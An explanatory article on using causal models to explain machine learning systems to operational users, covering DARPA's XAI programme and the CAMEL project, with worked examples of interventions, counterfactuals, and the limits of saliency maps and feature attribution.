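# Causal models for explaining how machine learning systems are trained and operate to the people who use them

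## Who are operational users, and what is a causal model?

A machine learning system learns its rules from examples or trial and error, rather than from a programmer who writes them. A causal model of such a system describes which factors influence its results, and by how much, so that a person can work out what would have changed a result. Researchers have proposed using causal models to explain machine learning to people who have no training in it but depend on it in military, intelligence and other critical work.

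Charles River Analytics' *CAMEL*, a project page by a research company in Massachusetts, describes a small-unit leader who has too few soldiers to hold a fortified position against an approaching enemy. The leader must decide whether to use an AI-controlled unmanned ground vehicle for supply and reconnaissance. The AI performs well on average but sometimes makes catastrophic errors that nobody can explain. The company invented this case to introduce its own product, but the difficulty is real, because average performance on past missions is a poor guide to how the AI will perform at this position against this enemy.

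The leader is an operational user, a person who acts on a system's output or works alongside the system but did not build it. An intelligence analyst is another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), describes analysts who receive recommendations from an algorithm and must choose which to pursue and which to report as evidence. They have to filter out false alarms and notice when the algorithm no longer matches current conditions.

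Developers, testers and regulators also need explanations, but for different decisions. A developer decides what to change in the system and can inspect its internals to find out. A tester decides whether the system is fit for use and under what conditions. A regulator decides whether an organisation may use the system, or whether the organisation has justified how it uses it. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, 2018) gives credit scoring and money laundering as fields where companies owe regulators that justification. An operational user cannot alter the system and decides, often quickly, whether to rely on it for the task at hand. Testers and operational users are somewhat hard to separate in practice. DARPA's call counts a "test operator" of a new autonomous system among its end users, because that person's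 findings determine how units will use the system on later missions.

Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the slides with which DARPA's programme manager presented the call to bidders, gives the user six questions to put to a system:

- Why did you do that?
- Why not something else?
- When do you succeed, and when do you fail?
- When can I trust you?
- How do I correct an error?

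The questions of why the system did something, and why it didn't do something else, are about a decision it has already made. The small-unit leader mostly needs to know beforehand when the vehicle fails. DARPA conceded in the call that correcting errors was beyond most machine learning techniques of the time.

### Where the proposal came from

DARPA published the call on 10 August 2016, arguing that improvements in AI had made it harder to explain. Early systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and failed on real problems. Machine learning worked better but produced nothing comparable that people could read. DARPA suggested three approaches: networks that learn more explainable features, alternative techniques whose structure is interpretable from the start (among which it listed causal models),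 and approximate models inferred by experimenting on a finished system from outside.

The programme began in May 2017. It had eleven development teams, a separate team working on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory as independent evaluator (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). Charles River Analytics led the development team working on Causal Models to Explain Learning (CAMEL), under a four-year contract worth close to $8 million. Its partners were Brown University, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and Roth Cognitive Engineering. The team planned to experiment on the trained system, fit a causal model to what happened, and turn that model into narratives for the user, according to Gunning's 2017 programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The proposed test problems included spotting pedestrians in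 images and playing the strategy game StarCraft. In *explainable artificial intelligence*, Charles River Analytics said it wanted users to "correctly interpret" the results of mission-critical systems.

The project's name suggests that it would explain learning, including how a system came to behave as it does as well as what it does now. Its stated aims were narrower. Brian Ruttenberg, who led the project at the start, spoke of causal models of the "operation" of machine learning systems. Gunning and Aha, who use the same word, add that CAMEL can describe how characteristics of the data influenced an outcome. This is much less than tracing a system's behaviour back to its training.

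### Training and operation

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through simple functions. It repeats this over many layers to produce an output, such as the probability that the image contains a pedestrian. During training, a procedure runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the weights change little. In image networks, the early layers typically come to respond to simple shapes and the later ones to complex structures. In operation, the weights usually stay fixed, and the network applies them to new inputs.

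Each step in a model's calculation can be simple while the overall effect of an input is hard to see. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the CAMEL team, illustrates this with a formula for the rent of a flat. In the direct version, the rent is 2.1 times the area plus 0.6 times the number of bedrooms plus 500, and anyone can see that a larger flat costs more. The second version uses the same two inputs to calculate two intermediate quantities, each a weighted sum, and then calculates the rent from those. Its numbers are arbitrary, and when they are multiplied out the rent falls by 0.48 for every extra unit of area, which hardly any reader would notice from the three equations. A deep network may have millions of such intermediate quantities.

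A reinforcement learning agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step it receives a description of the situation (the state), takes an action, and collects a reward, for instance points in a game. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that total reward goes up. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked with an agent whose neural network estimates a value Q for every action a in every state s:

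Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If an action earns 1 point now, the best continuation is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Training brings the network's estimates closer to the rewards that actually follow. In operation, the agent can take the action with the highest estimate.

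Training and operation call for different what-if questions. A user can ask what the vehicle would have done if the enemy had been further away, with its weights unchanged. A user can also ask how it would behave if its training had included more night patrols, which would have changed the weights. Watching only how a system operates can mislead an observer about what it learned in training. The CAMEL team's agent for the arcade game Amidar seemed to dodge its enemies skilfully, yet its scores dropped when the researchers removed one enemy, which ought to have made the game easier. The agent had learned how to respond to situations it met in training, but little that carried over to others.

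### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal model consists of a set of variables, a statement of which ones directly influence which, and a mechanism for each variable. The mechanism is a rule that gives the variable's value, or the probability of each possible value, from the values of the variables that directly influence it. People usually draw a causal model as a diagram with arrows from cause to effect. A neural network already fits this definition, with each neuron as a variable. Harradon and colleagues accept this but consider such a model useless for explanation, because telling users that a certain neuron caused a detection doesn't help them. They want concept variables, which stand for things the user can name, such as "head visible".

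An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the mechanisms that determine the others unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(x). Druce and colleagues describe it as changing one aspect of the environment while holding everything else constant. That is slightly too strict, because variables downstream of the change must be free to respond, or no intervention would have an effect.

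A constructed example shows why the do-operator is needed. A camera system looks for pedestrians, and every image contains one. Let W = 1 if the image was taken by day and 0 if at night, with probability 0.5 each. Let H = 1 if the pedestrian's head is visible, and Y = 1 if the system detects the pedestrian. Daylight affects both H and Y. The head is visible with probability 0.8 by day and 0.2 at night, and the system is more likely to detect the pedestrian by day whether or not the head is visible. By day, it detects the pedestrian with probability 0.9 if the head is visible and 0.6 if not. At night, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2. The expected results for 1,000 images are as follows.

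| Light | Head | Images | Detections | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | visible | 400 | 360 | 0.9 |
| Day | not visible | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Night | visible | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Night | not visible | 400 | 80 | 0.2 |

An analyst who has only the system's logs, which don't record the light, will compare images with and without a visible head. Of the 500 images with a visible head, 410 have detections, so P(Y=1 | H=1) = 0.82. Of the 500 without one, 140 have detections, so P(Y=1 | H=0) = 0.28. The analyst might conclude that a visible head raises the chance of detection by the difference, 0.54.

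But four fifths of the images with a visible head were taken in daylight, compared with one fifth of the images without one. Part of the difference is due to daylight, which is a confounder, a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect and so makes them vary together.

To find the effect of the head itself, one applies the rule for interventions that Harradon and colleagues take from Pearl. Without an intervention, the probability of any combination of values is the product of the mechanisms:

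P(W, H, Y) = P(W) · P(H | W) · P(Y | W, H)

Setting H by intervention deletes the middle factor, because the light no longer has any say in whether the head is visible. The other two stay. Day and night therefore keep their original weights of one half each:

P(Y=1 | do(H=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(Y=1 | do(H=0)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

The association of 0.54 overstates the effect of 0.30 by 0.24. The excess comes entirely from daylight, which adds 0.4 to the detection rate regardless of what the head is doing. The share of daytime images differs by 0.6 between the two groups, and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

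Suppose the analyst's unit now considers mounting the camera higher, so that heads are always visible. From the logs, the unit would expect a detection rate of 0.82, but it would get 0.70 overall and 0.50 at night. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. Harradon and colleagues compare an intervention with no intervention. Without the intervention the detection rate is 0.55, so by their measure making the head visible has an effect of 0.15. A different comparison can give a different figure that is also correct, so a user who is given only one figure should also be told what was compared.

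A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. In Charles River Analytics' sample dialogue, a user asks why an agent attacked and is told that it would have retreated if a certain enemy's health had been 50% higher. Counterfactuals require more of a model than interventions do. Suppose the camera system missed a pedestrian in a night image with no visible head, and we want to know whether it would have detected the pedestrian had the head been visible. The figure of 0.5 for night images with a visible head does not answer this, because it is an average over all night images and the system missed this one. Of every 100 night images without a visible head, the system misses 80 and catches 20; with heads visible, it would catch 50. If those 50 include all of the original 20, then 30 of the 80 misses would have become detections,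 a probability of 0.375. If they include none of the 20, the probability is 50 in 80, or 0.625. The probabilities in the table are compatible with either answer. A more detailed model could narrow the range, and so could rerunning the system on an edited image, if someone can add a visible head without changing anything else.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

DARPA's call asks for explanations that let users "appropriately trust" a system. The word "appropriately" matters because users may become more confident in a system without understanding it any better. Trust in the everyday sense is a feeling, and researchers commonly measure it by questionnaire. Druce, Harradon and Tittle asked 18 participants to rate, among other things, their confidence in a game-playing agent. Those who saw explanations gave higher trust ratings but were hardly better at predicting how the agent would perform.

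Appropriate reliance means using the system where it does better than the alternative and not using it where it does worse. The CAMEL team designed its StarCraft task so that players' actions would show their reliance on the AI. A player defends a base with two groups of marines and may hand one group to the AI. The AI helps in some situations and does harm in others.

Some invented figures for the small-unit leader illustrate the difference. Suppose the vehicle completes 95% of its reconnaissance tasks by day and 45% by night, soldiers complete 75% at any hour, and 80% of tasks take place by day. A leader who trusts the vehicle completely and always sends it will see 85% of tasks completed, while one who distrusts it completely and always sends soldiers will see 75%. A leader who sends the vehicle by day and soldiers by night will see 91%, and the only mental model this requires is a correct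 belief about when the vehicle fails. But that belief has to be about the cause of the failures. If cold disables the vehicle, and nights merely happened to be cold during the trials, a leader following the same rule will send the vehicle out on freezing mornings and keep it back on warm nights when it would have worked.

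## Why explain a system by causes rather than by highlights, confidence scores or examples?

Harradon and colleagues hold that explanations "must be" causal models. They reason that a person who asks why a network made a decision is asking which changes to the input would have altered the output and which would not. In the same paper they make a weaker claim, that a causal model is an "effective, and often necessary, tool". Software can also highlight the parts of an image that affected a result, tell operational users how confident the system is, or retrieve similar past cases, but none of these is an explanation if the stronger claim is right.

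### Woodward's account of explanation

Harradon and colleagues base the claim on the work of the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that explaining a result means showing what it depends on. According to Woodward (1997), a good explanation lets people answer "what if things had been different" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* lists what such an explanation needs: a true causal rule, E = f(C), that links the effect E to its cause C; the value C had in this case, which together with the rule implies the effect; and a way to work out from the rule how E would have differed had C been different.

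An explanation needs more than a true rule from which the result follows. Men who take birth control pills don't become pregnant, so we can deduce that John Jones, a man who takes them, won't become pregnant. But the pills don't explain why, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them.

Causal rules also have limits. Woodward calls a rule invariant under the interventions for which it remains correct. For example, Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the force with which a spring resists being stretched, but it no longer holds if someone stretches the spring so far that it breaks.

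### The argument and its weak points

Applied to machine learning, the argument for causal models has four steps:

1. To explain why a system produced a result is to say what change would have altered it.
2. A statement about what a change would have altered is a causal claim.
3. Users have many such questions, including some that nobody foresaw, so they need a model that can answer them rather than a single answer.
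4. The variables in the model must be things that users can name.

Research on how people explain things to each other gives good support for linking explanation to change. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of over 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Miller found that people's explanations are contrastive, meaning they answer "why this rather than that?". *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes judging whether people can understand an AI system by whether they can answer what-if questions about it. This test is easier to meet than one that requires predicting the system's output. A tenant who knows only that each extra bedroom adds 0.6 to the rent can predict how much another bedroom would add, but not the total rent.

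Some good explanations, however, are not causal. Woodward (2000) says he did not intend his account to cover non-causal explanations, "if there are such", so Harradon and colleagues go further than the philosopher they cite. Suppose a commander asks route-planning software for a patrol that crosses each of a town's seven bridges exactly once, and the software reports that no such route exists. Euler proved this for the bridges of Königsberg in 1736. Each of the town's four land areas had an odd number of bridges, but a route that crosses every bridge exactly once can have at most two such areas, its start and its end. This explanation is mathematical, and facts about how the software works would not improve it.

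Woodward (2018), in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, considers loosening his account to admit such cases. One option is to still require explanations to answer what-if questions, but allow answers that hold for mathematical reasons. The bridges fit this well, since removing any one of the seven would make the route possible.

Other explanations cite a purpose. Miller's survey reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". A leader who hears that the vehicle turned back to save fuel has learned its purpose, and may find that more useful than a causal diagram. The purpose is useful because it implies an answer to a what-if question, namely that the vehicle would have gone on with a full tank. If the vehicle also turns back with a full tank, the explanation was wrong. Observers easily see a purpose that isn't there, as with the Amidar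 agent that seemed to dodge its enemies. An explanation by purpose therefore need not be a causal model, but someone still has to test it by intervening.

What-if answers about a system are clearly causal claims, but users can mistake what the claims are about. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble separating causes in the model from causes in the world. For example, a system might predict which trucks will break down partly from whether a warning light is on. Disconnecting the light would lower the predicted risk, so the light is a cause of the prediction, but the truck would be just as likely to break down. A causal model of the system helps an officer understand the prediction, but a mechanic needs a causal model of the truck.

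The need for a whole causal model is more doubtful. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes giving people single counterfactuals, such as telling an applicant who earns £30,000 that they would have got the loan if they earned £45,000. One can find such an answer by running the system repeatedly on altered inputs, without any causal model.

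White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, argue that showing someone a single altered case that would have got a different decision leaves out most of what matters. In their example, a bank's system turns down Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and he learns that $35,000 would have been enough. He can't tell whether every extra dollar helped or nothing changed until exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would do if he also enrolled on an MBA. They think an explanation should also include an equation for how the system behaves in cases close to his. Their method, CLEAR, runs the system on many altered copies of the case, fits an equation to the results, and checks the equation's predictions against the system. In one test, a network gave a person a probability of 0.26 of earning over $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised the probability to 0.57, while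 the equation predicted 0.61. The error of 0.04 is a measure of fidelity, which is how well an explanation's predictions match what the system does.

Single counterfactuals also work poorly for images, because the smallest change that flips a network's output may be an adversarial example, a faint pattern of pixels that no person would notice. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) argues that counterfactual explanations of deep networks can be adversarial examples. Such explanations are true but useless to someone deciding where to put a camera.

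### What saliency maps show

A saliency map colours each part of an image by how much it affects the system's output. A Jacobian map uses the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the output changes as the pixel changes. A perturbation map is made by blurring one small region at a time and recording how much the output changes. An object map is made by covering a whole object with the background colour and recording the change in the agent's Q-values. If blurring the area around a ball lowers the agent's score for "go left" from 2.0 to 0.5, and blurring a corner lowers it only to 1.9, the ball might get a saliency of 1.5 and the corner 0.1.

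These maps are made by changing the input, but only its pixels. A user who wants to know how an agent responds to enemies needs to see how moving an enemy changes what the agent does. Blurring a patch can also produce an image the game would never display, and the network's response to such an image may mean little.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, a partner in CAMEL, tested whether maps support the conclusions people draw from them. In 11 papers from a set of 90, they found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on the three kinds of map above or on attention maps, which display how a network weights parts of its input. All 46 claims treated bright areas as the agent's focus. Forty also explained its behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim without such evidence was that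 an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone might refute this.

They then tested three claims of their own, formed by watching agents play alongside the maps, so the results don't show how often the 46 claims fail. They trained agents on the Atari games Breakout and Amidar. Rewritten versions of the games let them move objects and have the screen redrawn correctly. They made Jacobian, perturbation and object maps of the altered scenes.

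In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by sliding the whole brick pattern sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels, the brightness should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the brightness depended on location, weakening when the tunnel moved left and strengthening when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern of brightness.

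In the game Amidar, an agent has to cover a maze while avoiding enemies. Saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the agent's own figure, which suggested that the agent might use the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the display to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or counted it down from 3,000. These changes worsened play by differing amounts, typically because the agent died early, but the score's brightness on the maps hardly changed. For all three types of saliency map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency stayed below 0.3. The score evidently affected the agent's play, but the maps couldn't show how, because they looked similar even when the play was quite different.

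The remaining claim was that the Amidar agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies, because enemies seemed brighter on the maps when they were close. On the object maps, distance and brightness were at most weakly related over 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies had almost no effect. On the perturbation maps, closer enemies were somewhat brighter in recorded play, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13, so someone watching ordinary play would have seen a real pattern but drawn the wrong conclusion about its cause.

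The experiment covered two games and one kind of agent. Its tests of the tunnels and the enemies measured the map's brightness rather than the agent's behaviour. An agent could avoid nearby enemies without its map lighting up around them, so these tests show that the map is unreliable evidence for the claim about the agent, but not whether the claim is true. Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers must then test in other ways.

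Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about feature attribution, the wider family of methods that give each input feature a share of the credit for an output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods, including the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline input. If the model is reasonably flexible and there are no strong extra assumptions, users cannot count on these shares to help them predict how the model would respond to a change any better than random guessing.

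In a hypothetical detector whose only input is brightness, the score rises from 0 in complete darkness to 0.8 at brightness 5, then falls steadily to 0.6 at brightness 10 because of glare. At brightness 8, the score is 0.68. With darkness as the baseline, brightness must get all the credit, +0.68. A user who takes this to mean that more light helps, and turns the brightness up to 9, will lower the score to 0.64.

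Such misreadings appear in published papers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists examples, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. No standard method supports this claim without strong assumptions.

Researchers can read too much into causal experiments as well. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models with the evidence for them. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. In some papers, researchers altered a component, saw the output change, and called the component "the" circuit responsible, although other components might do the same job. This was a pilot study, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch between wording and evidence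 to the field's immature vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

### Confidence scores and track records

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that the system is right in 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8. Such a score can help people rely on the system appropriately without giving them any cause. The small-unit leader, whose soldiers complete 75% of reconnaissance tasks, only needs to send the vehicle when its score is above 0.75 and soldiers otherwise. A track record broken down by conditions can serve the same purpose. For routine tasks in familiar conditions, accuracy on test data alone seems able to justify trust, although White and Garcez maintain that it cannot.

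A confidence score is calibrated only for a particular mix of cases, however. Suppose the constructed camera system from earlier gives a score of 0.82 when the pedestrian's head is visible and 0.28 when it isn't. This score is perfectly calibrated on the 1,000 logged images, half of which were taken at night. If the unit moves to night patrols only, the true rates are 0.5 and 0.2, and the score is badly overconfident. A causal model that includes light gives the correct rates for night. A score that took light into account would too, but someone would first have to know that light matters.

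A confidence score also leaves out the effects of possible actions. When the score is low at night, the leader can't tell from it whether to bring a lamp, choose another route or wait until dawn. The leader could compare these interventions using a causal model that includes the relevant variables.

Both have more trouble with conditions that nobody has met yet. Joshi and colleagues cite language-model interpretation tools that did well in tests but then failed on different kinds of data. They argue that in safety-critical uses one has to ask why a method works and when it will stop working. A causal model helps only as far as its mechanisms still hold in the new conditions, a property Woodward calls invariance. If engineers fitted the camera model in clear weather, its figures for a foggy night are guesses, though the user can at least see that fog is not among its variables.

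### Similar past cases

Suppose a system flags a ship as a likely smuggler and displays the three most similar ships from its records, all of which turned out to be smuggling. The analyst learns which kind of ship the system groups it with, and can apply knowledge the system lacks, for instance that one of the three was an unusual case. But all four ships had called at the same port, flew the same flag and had switched off their transponders. The examples don't show which of these features affected the decision, or whether the system would have flagged the ship with its transponder on. To find out, the analyst has to change one feature and run the system again. The similarity also doesn't show that the earlier cases influenced what the system learned.

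Martens and colleagues warn that examples can also reveal sensitive details about people in the training data. In intelligence work, those details might identify a source.

Examples still have a clear use within a causal explanation. The variables in Harradon and colleagues' causal model are unnamed patterns of activity inside a network. For a given pattern, the researchers displayed the images that produced the most similar activity, so a viewer could see, for instance, that the pattern picked out birds' heads.

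### The weights as a complete causal model

The requirement that users can name the variables is hard to reconcile with Woodward's account. If the best explanation is the one that answers the most what-if questions, the best explanation of a network is its full list of weights, from which one can calculate the effect of any change to any neuron. Franklin-Hall (2016) raises this objection in general form in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, arguing that Woodward's standard seems never to favour a high-level explanation over a more detailed one.

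Harradon and colleagues reply that a model made of neurons serves users poorly. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether moving to concepts loses anything. Woodward's better reply, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a coarse variable can screen off the detail beneath it. Once the coarse variable's value is known, the detail makes no further difference to the result. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas approximately screen off the motions of its molecules.

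In a pedestrian detector, many patterns of neuron activity may correspond to a visible head. If the network detects the pedestrian with a probability of about 0.9 whichever pattern occurs, a user who knows that the head is visible can ignore the neurons and predict the output just as well. If half the patterns give 0.99 and the other half 0.81, the average is still 0.9, but no pattern gives that probability. Harradon and colleagues set a similar condition for their concept variables. Ideally, a model built from these variables would give the same probabilities for inputs and outputs as the neuron-level model, and the same effects when someone intervenes on the input. Only experiments can establish how closely a given set of concepts meets this condition.

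*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that explanation methods applied after training can work but aren't guaranteed to, because standard training aims only at good predictions and doesn't tie those predictions to variables that could explain them. Even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary, since the same result may have several. Martens and colleagues describe how a company could exploit this. In their example, the manufacturer of an autonomous vehicle blames a crash on the poor state of the road and doesn't mention that the vehicle braked late. Both may be true causes, but a user who hears only about the road will expect the vehicle to be safe on a better one.

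## How can a neural network's internal computation be described as causes a person can name?

If an engineer sets neuron 512 of a pedestrian detector to zero and a detection disappears, the neuron was a cause of that detection, but a small-unit leader cannot use that fact. Harradon and colleagues add that there is no special reason to choose neurons as the variables of a causal model. Someone could insert two layers into a network, the second exactly undoing the first. The output would stay the same for every image, but the neurons between the new layers could carry almost any mixture of the original signals.

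They state their two conditions for moving from neurons to concept variables as formulas. Let I stand for the network's inputs, O for its outputs, R for the activity of its neurons and C for the concepts:

Σ_R P(O, I, R) = Σ_C P(O, I, C)

P(O, I | R, do(i)) = P(O, I | C, do(i))

The upper condition sums over the intermediate variables, so the two models only have to agree about inputs and outputs. The lower condition covers changes to the input. For example, if painting over a pedestrian's head lowers the network's probability of a detection from 0.9 to 0.6, the concept model must predict the same drop.

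### From neurons to concept images

Harradon and colleagues find the concepts using autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to compress an input into a code and then rebuild the input from the code. They attach one to each of several layers of the detector. Each autoencoder turns its layer's activity a into a code c(a), then decodes this into a reconstruction d(c(a)). The code is a stack of concept images, each a coarse map of where some pattern occurs in the picture.

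Training the autoencoder reduces a weighted sum of three penalties, or losses:

L_shallow = |d(c(a)) − a|

L_deep = KL( r(a) ‖ r(d(c(a))) )

L = λ₁ · L_shallow + λ₂ · L_deep + λ₃ · L_interpretability

The shallow loss adds up the absolute differences between the original and rebuilt activity. In the deep loss, r stands for all the later layers of the detector, so this loss compares the detector's final output with and without the autoencoder. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the original detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and the version with the autoencoder gives 0.8, the deep loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. If the version with the autoencoder gave 0.5 instead, the loss would be about 0.37.

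Harradon and colleagues weight the deep loss much more heavily than the shallow one, so the code can lose details of the layer's activity as long as the detector still gives the same output. The interpretability loss favours codes in which few concepts are active at once and each covers smooth, connected areas. This makes the concept images tidier, but the formula doesn't refer to heads or feet, so a tidy image may still not match anything a person can name.

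They train the autoencoder for the shallowest layer first, insert it into the detector, and then train the next. Once all the autoencoders are in place, they pass images through the detector, switch off each concept image independently with probability 0.1 by setting it to zero everywhere, and record how the later concepts and the output respond. They intervene on the code because setting individual neurons to arbitrary values could create activity that no image would cause. They expect the decoder to have learned which patterns of activity occur together. That is plausible, although the decoder may not have been trained on codes with a whole concept missing.

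Next, they average each concept image into a single number and sort the numbers into two bins, roughly "low" and "high". This loses the concept's location in the picture but keeps the causal model small enough to fit. The model is a Bayesian network, in which every variable has a table giving its probabilities for each combination of values of its direct causes. A concept with ten causes needs a table of 1,024 rows if each cause has two values, and nearly ten million if each has five.

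In this model, Harradon and colleagues draw an arrow from every concept in one layer to every concept in the next, following the order in which the detector computes, and make the shallowest concepts depend on the image's label. They don't discover these arrows from data, and use the experiments only to estimate the probabilities. Finally, they rank the concepts by their expected causal effect on the output.

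### What the pedestrian detector yielded

They tried the method on three combinations of network and dataset, two with photographs of pedestrians and one with birds. In VGG16, a widely used image network, tested on the pedestrian photographs, the top concept had an expected causal effect of 0.175. A concept that seemed to pick out a person's outline came second with 0.097, and one that seemed to pick out feet had 0.0007. In one photograph, the outline concept had the largest individual effect, 0.13.

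Harradon and colleagues chose the names "outline" and "feet" by looking at the most similar photographs for each concept. They did not name the top concept, which appears only as "feature 6 of level 4", a label hardly more useful to an operational user than "neuron 512". The strongest concept in each layer is also weaker in layers farther from the output, falling from 0.175 in the deepest layer to 0.017 in the shallowest, so a high rank may partly reflect a concept's position in the network.

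Harradon and colleagues call their work an early investigation, and its evidence is thin. They set the loss weights by inspecting results and changing the weights by factors of ten until the output "seemed reasonable". They don't report how closely the finished Bayesian network meets their two conditions, and they didn't test whether the concepts helped any user.

### What the expected causal effect measures

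The ranking depends on a measure that is easy to misread. For a concept X with value x and an output y, Harradon and colleagues define

Effect(x → y) = P(y | do(x), Z′) − P(y | Z′)

Expected effect = Σ_x P(x | Z) · Effect(x → y)

Z is everything known about the case, and Z′ is the part of Z that X does not affect. The expected effect is the average of the effects of X's possible values, with each effect weighted by the probability of that value given Z.

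In the constructed daylight example, making every head visible had an effect of +0.15 on the detection rate of 0.55. Hiding every head lowers the rate to 0.40, an effect of −0.15. Without any evidence about a particular image, the head is visible with probability 0.5, and the expected effect is

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × (−0.15) = 0

A user who saw this zero might conclude that heads don't affect the system, but making them visible instead of hiding them raises the detection rate by 0.30.

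Now suppose the system has detected a pedestrian. Of the 550 detections, 410 have a visible head, so the probability that the head is visible rises to 0.745. The detection lies downstream of the head, so it changes the weights but leaves the two effects as they were:

0.745 × 0.15 + 0.255 × (−0.15) ≈ 0.07

For missed pedestrians, whose heads are visible in only 90 of 450 images, the same calculation gives −0.09. The measure therefore differs from an average treatment effect, which compares a visible head with a hidden one and would be 0.30 in all three cases.

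In this example, the expected effect is 0.30 × (w − p), where w is the probability of a visible head given all the evidence and p is its probability given only Z′. If an image shows a head, w is 1. For an image taken by day, p is 0.8 and the expected effect is 0.06, while for one taken at night, p is 0.2 and the expected effect is 0.24. The head adds 0.30 to the detection rate in both cases, but the daytime result is smaller because a visible head is more likely by day. A concept that is present in almost every image will score close to zero, however heavily the detector depends on it.

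Harradon and colleagues suggest that the feet concept's score of 0.0007 may mean that visible feet have little effect on detection. It could also mean that the concept hardly varied across the photographs. A leader deciding whether a low wall will hide patrols from the detector needs to know which explanation is right, and would find the difference in detection between visible and hidden feet more useful than this score.

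### Causal abstraction and the swapping test

Harradon and colleagues' two conditions concern inputs and outputs. A user may also ask about a step in between, such as whether the detector would still have found the pedestrian if it had failed to recognise the head. A concept model could get this wrong even if it predicted every output correctly. The later theory of causal abstraction, set out in general form in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), also requires the simple model and the network to give matching results when someone intervenes on the intermediate steps.

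Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the requirement as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The map τ translates the state of the network L into the variables of the simple model H, and ω translates an intervention i on the network into one on the simple model. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the simple model with it.

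Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The child sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs are matched or both are mismatched, and "no" if only one is matched. A simple algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables, B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second pair matches. The algorithm answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

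Let the numbers x₁ to x₄ stand for the four objects. The first layer of a small network, simplified from theirs, computes

n₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), n₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), n₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), n₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair matches, n₁ and n₂ are both 0; otherwise, one of them is positive. Together they correspond to B₁, and n₃ and n₄ to B₂. The later layers compare the two.

The standard test of such a claim is an interchange intervention, which copies an intermediate value from one run into another. Suppose the base input is 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs match, and the source input is 1, 0, 1, 0, where neither does. In the algorithm, copying B₁ from the source into the base makes the first pair count as mismatched while the second still matches, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". In the network, a researcher copies n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 0 from the source run into the base run, and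 the output is also "no". If the researcher had wrongly taken n₁ and n₃ to be B₁, the copied values would have marked both pairs as mismatched, and the network would have output "yes".

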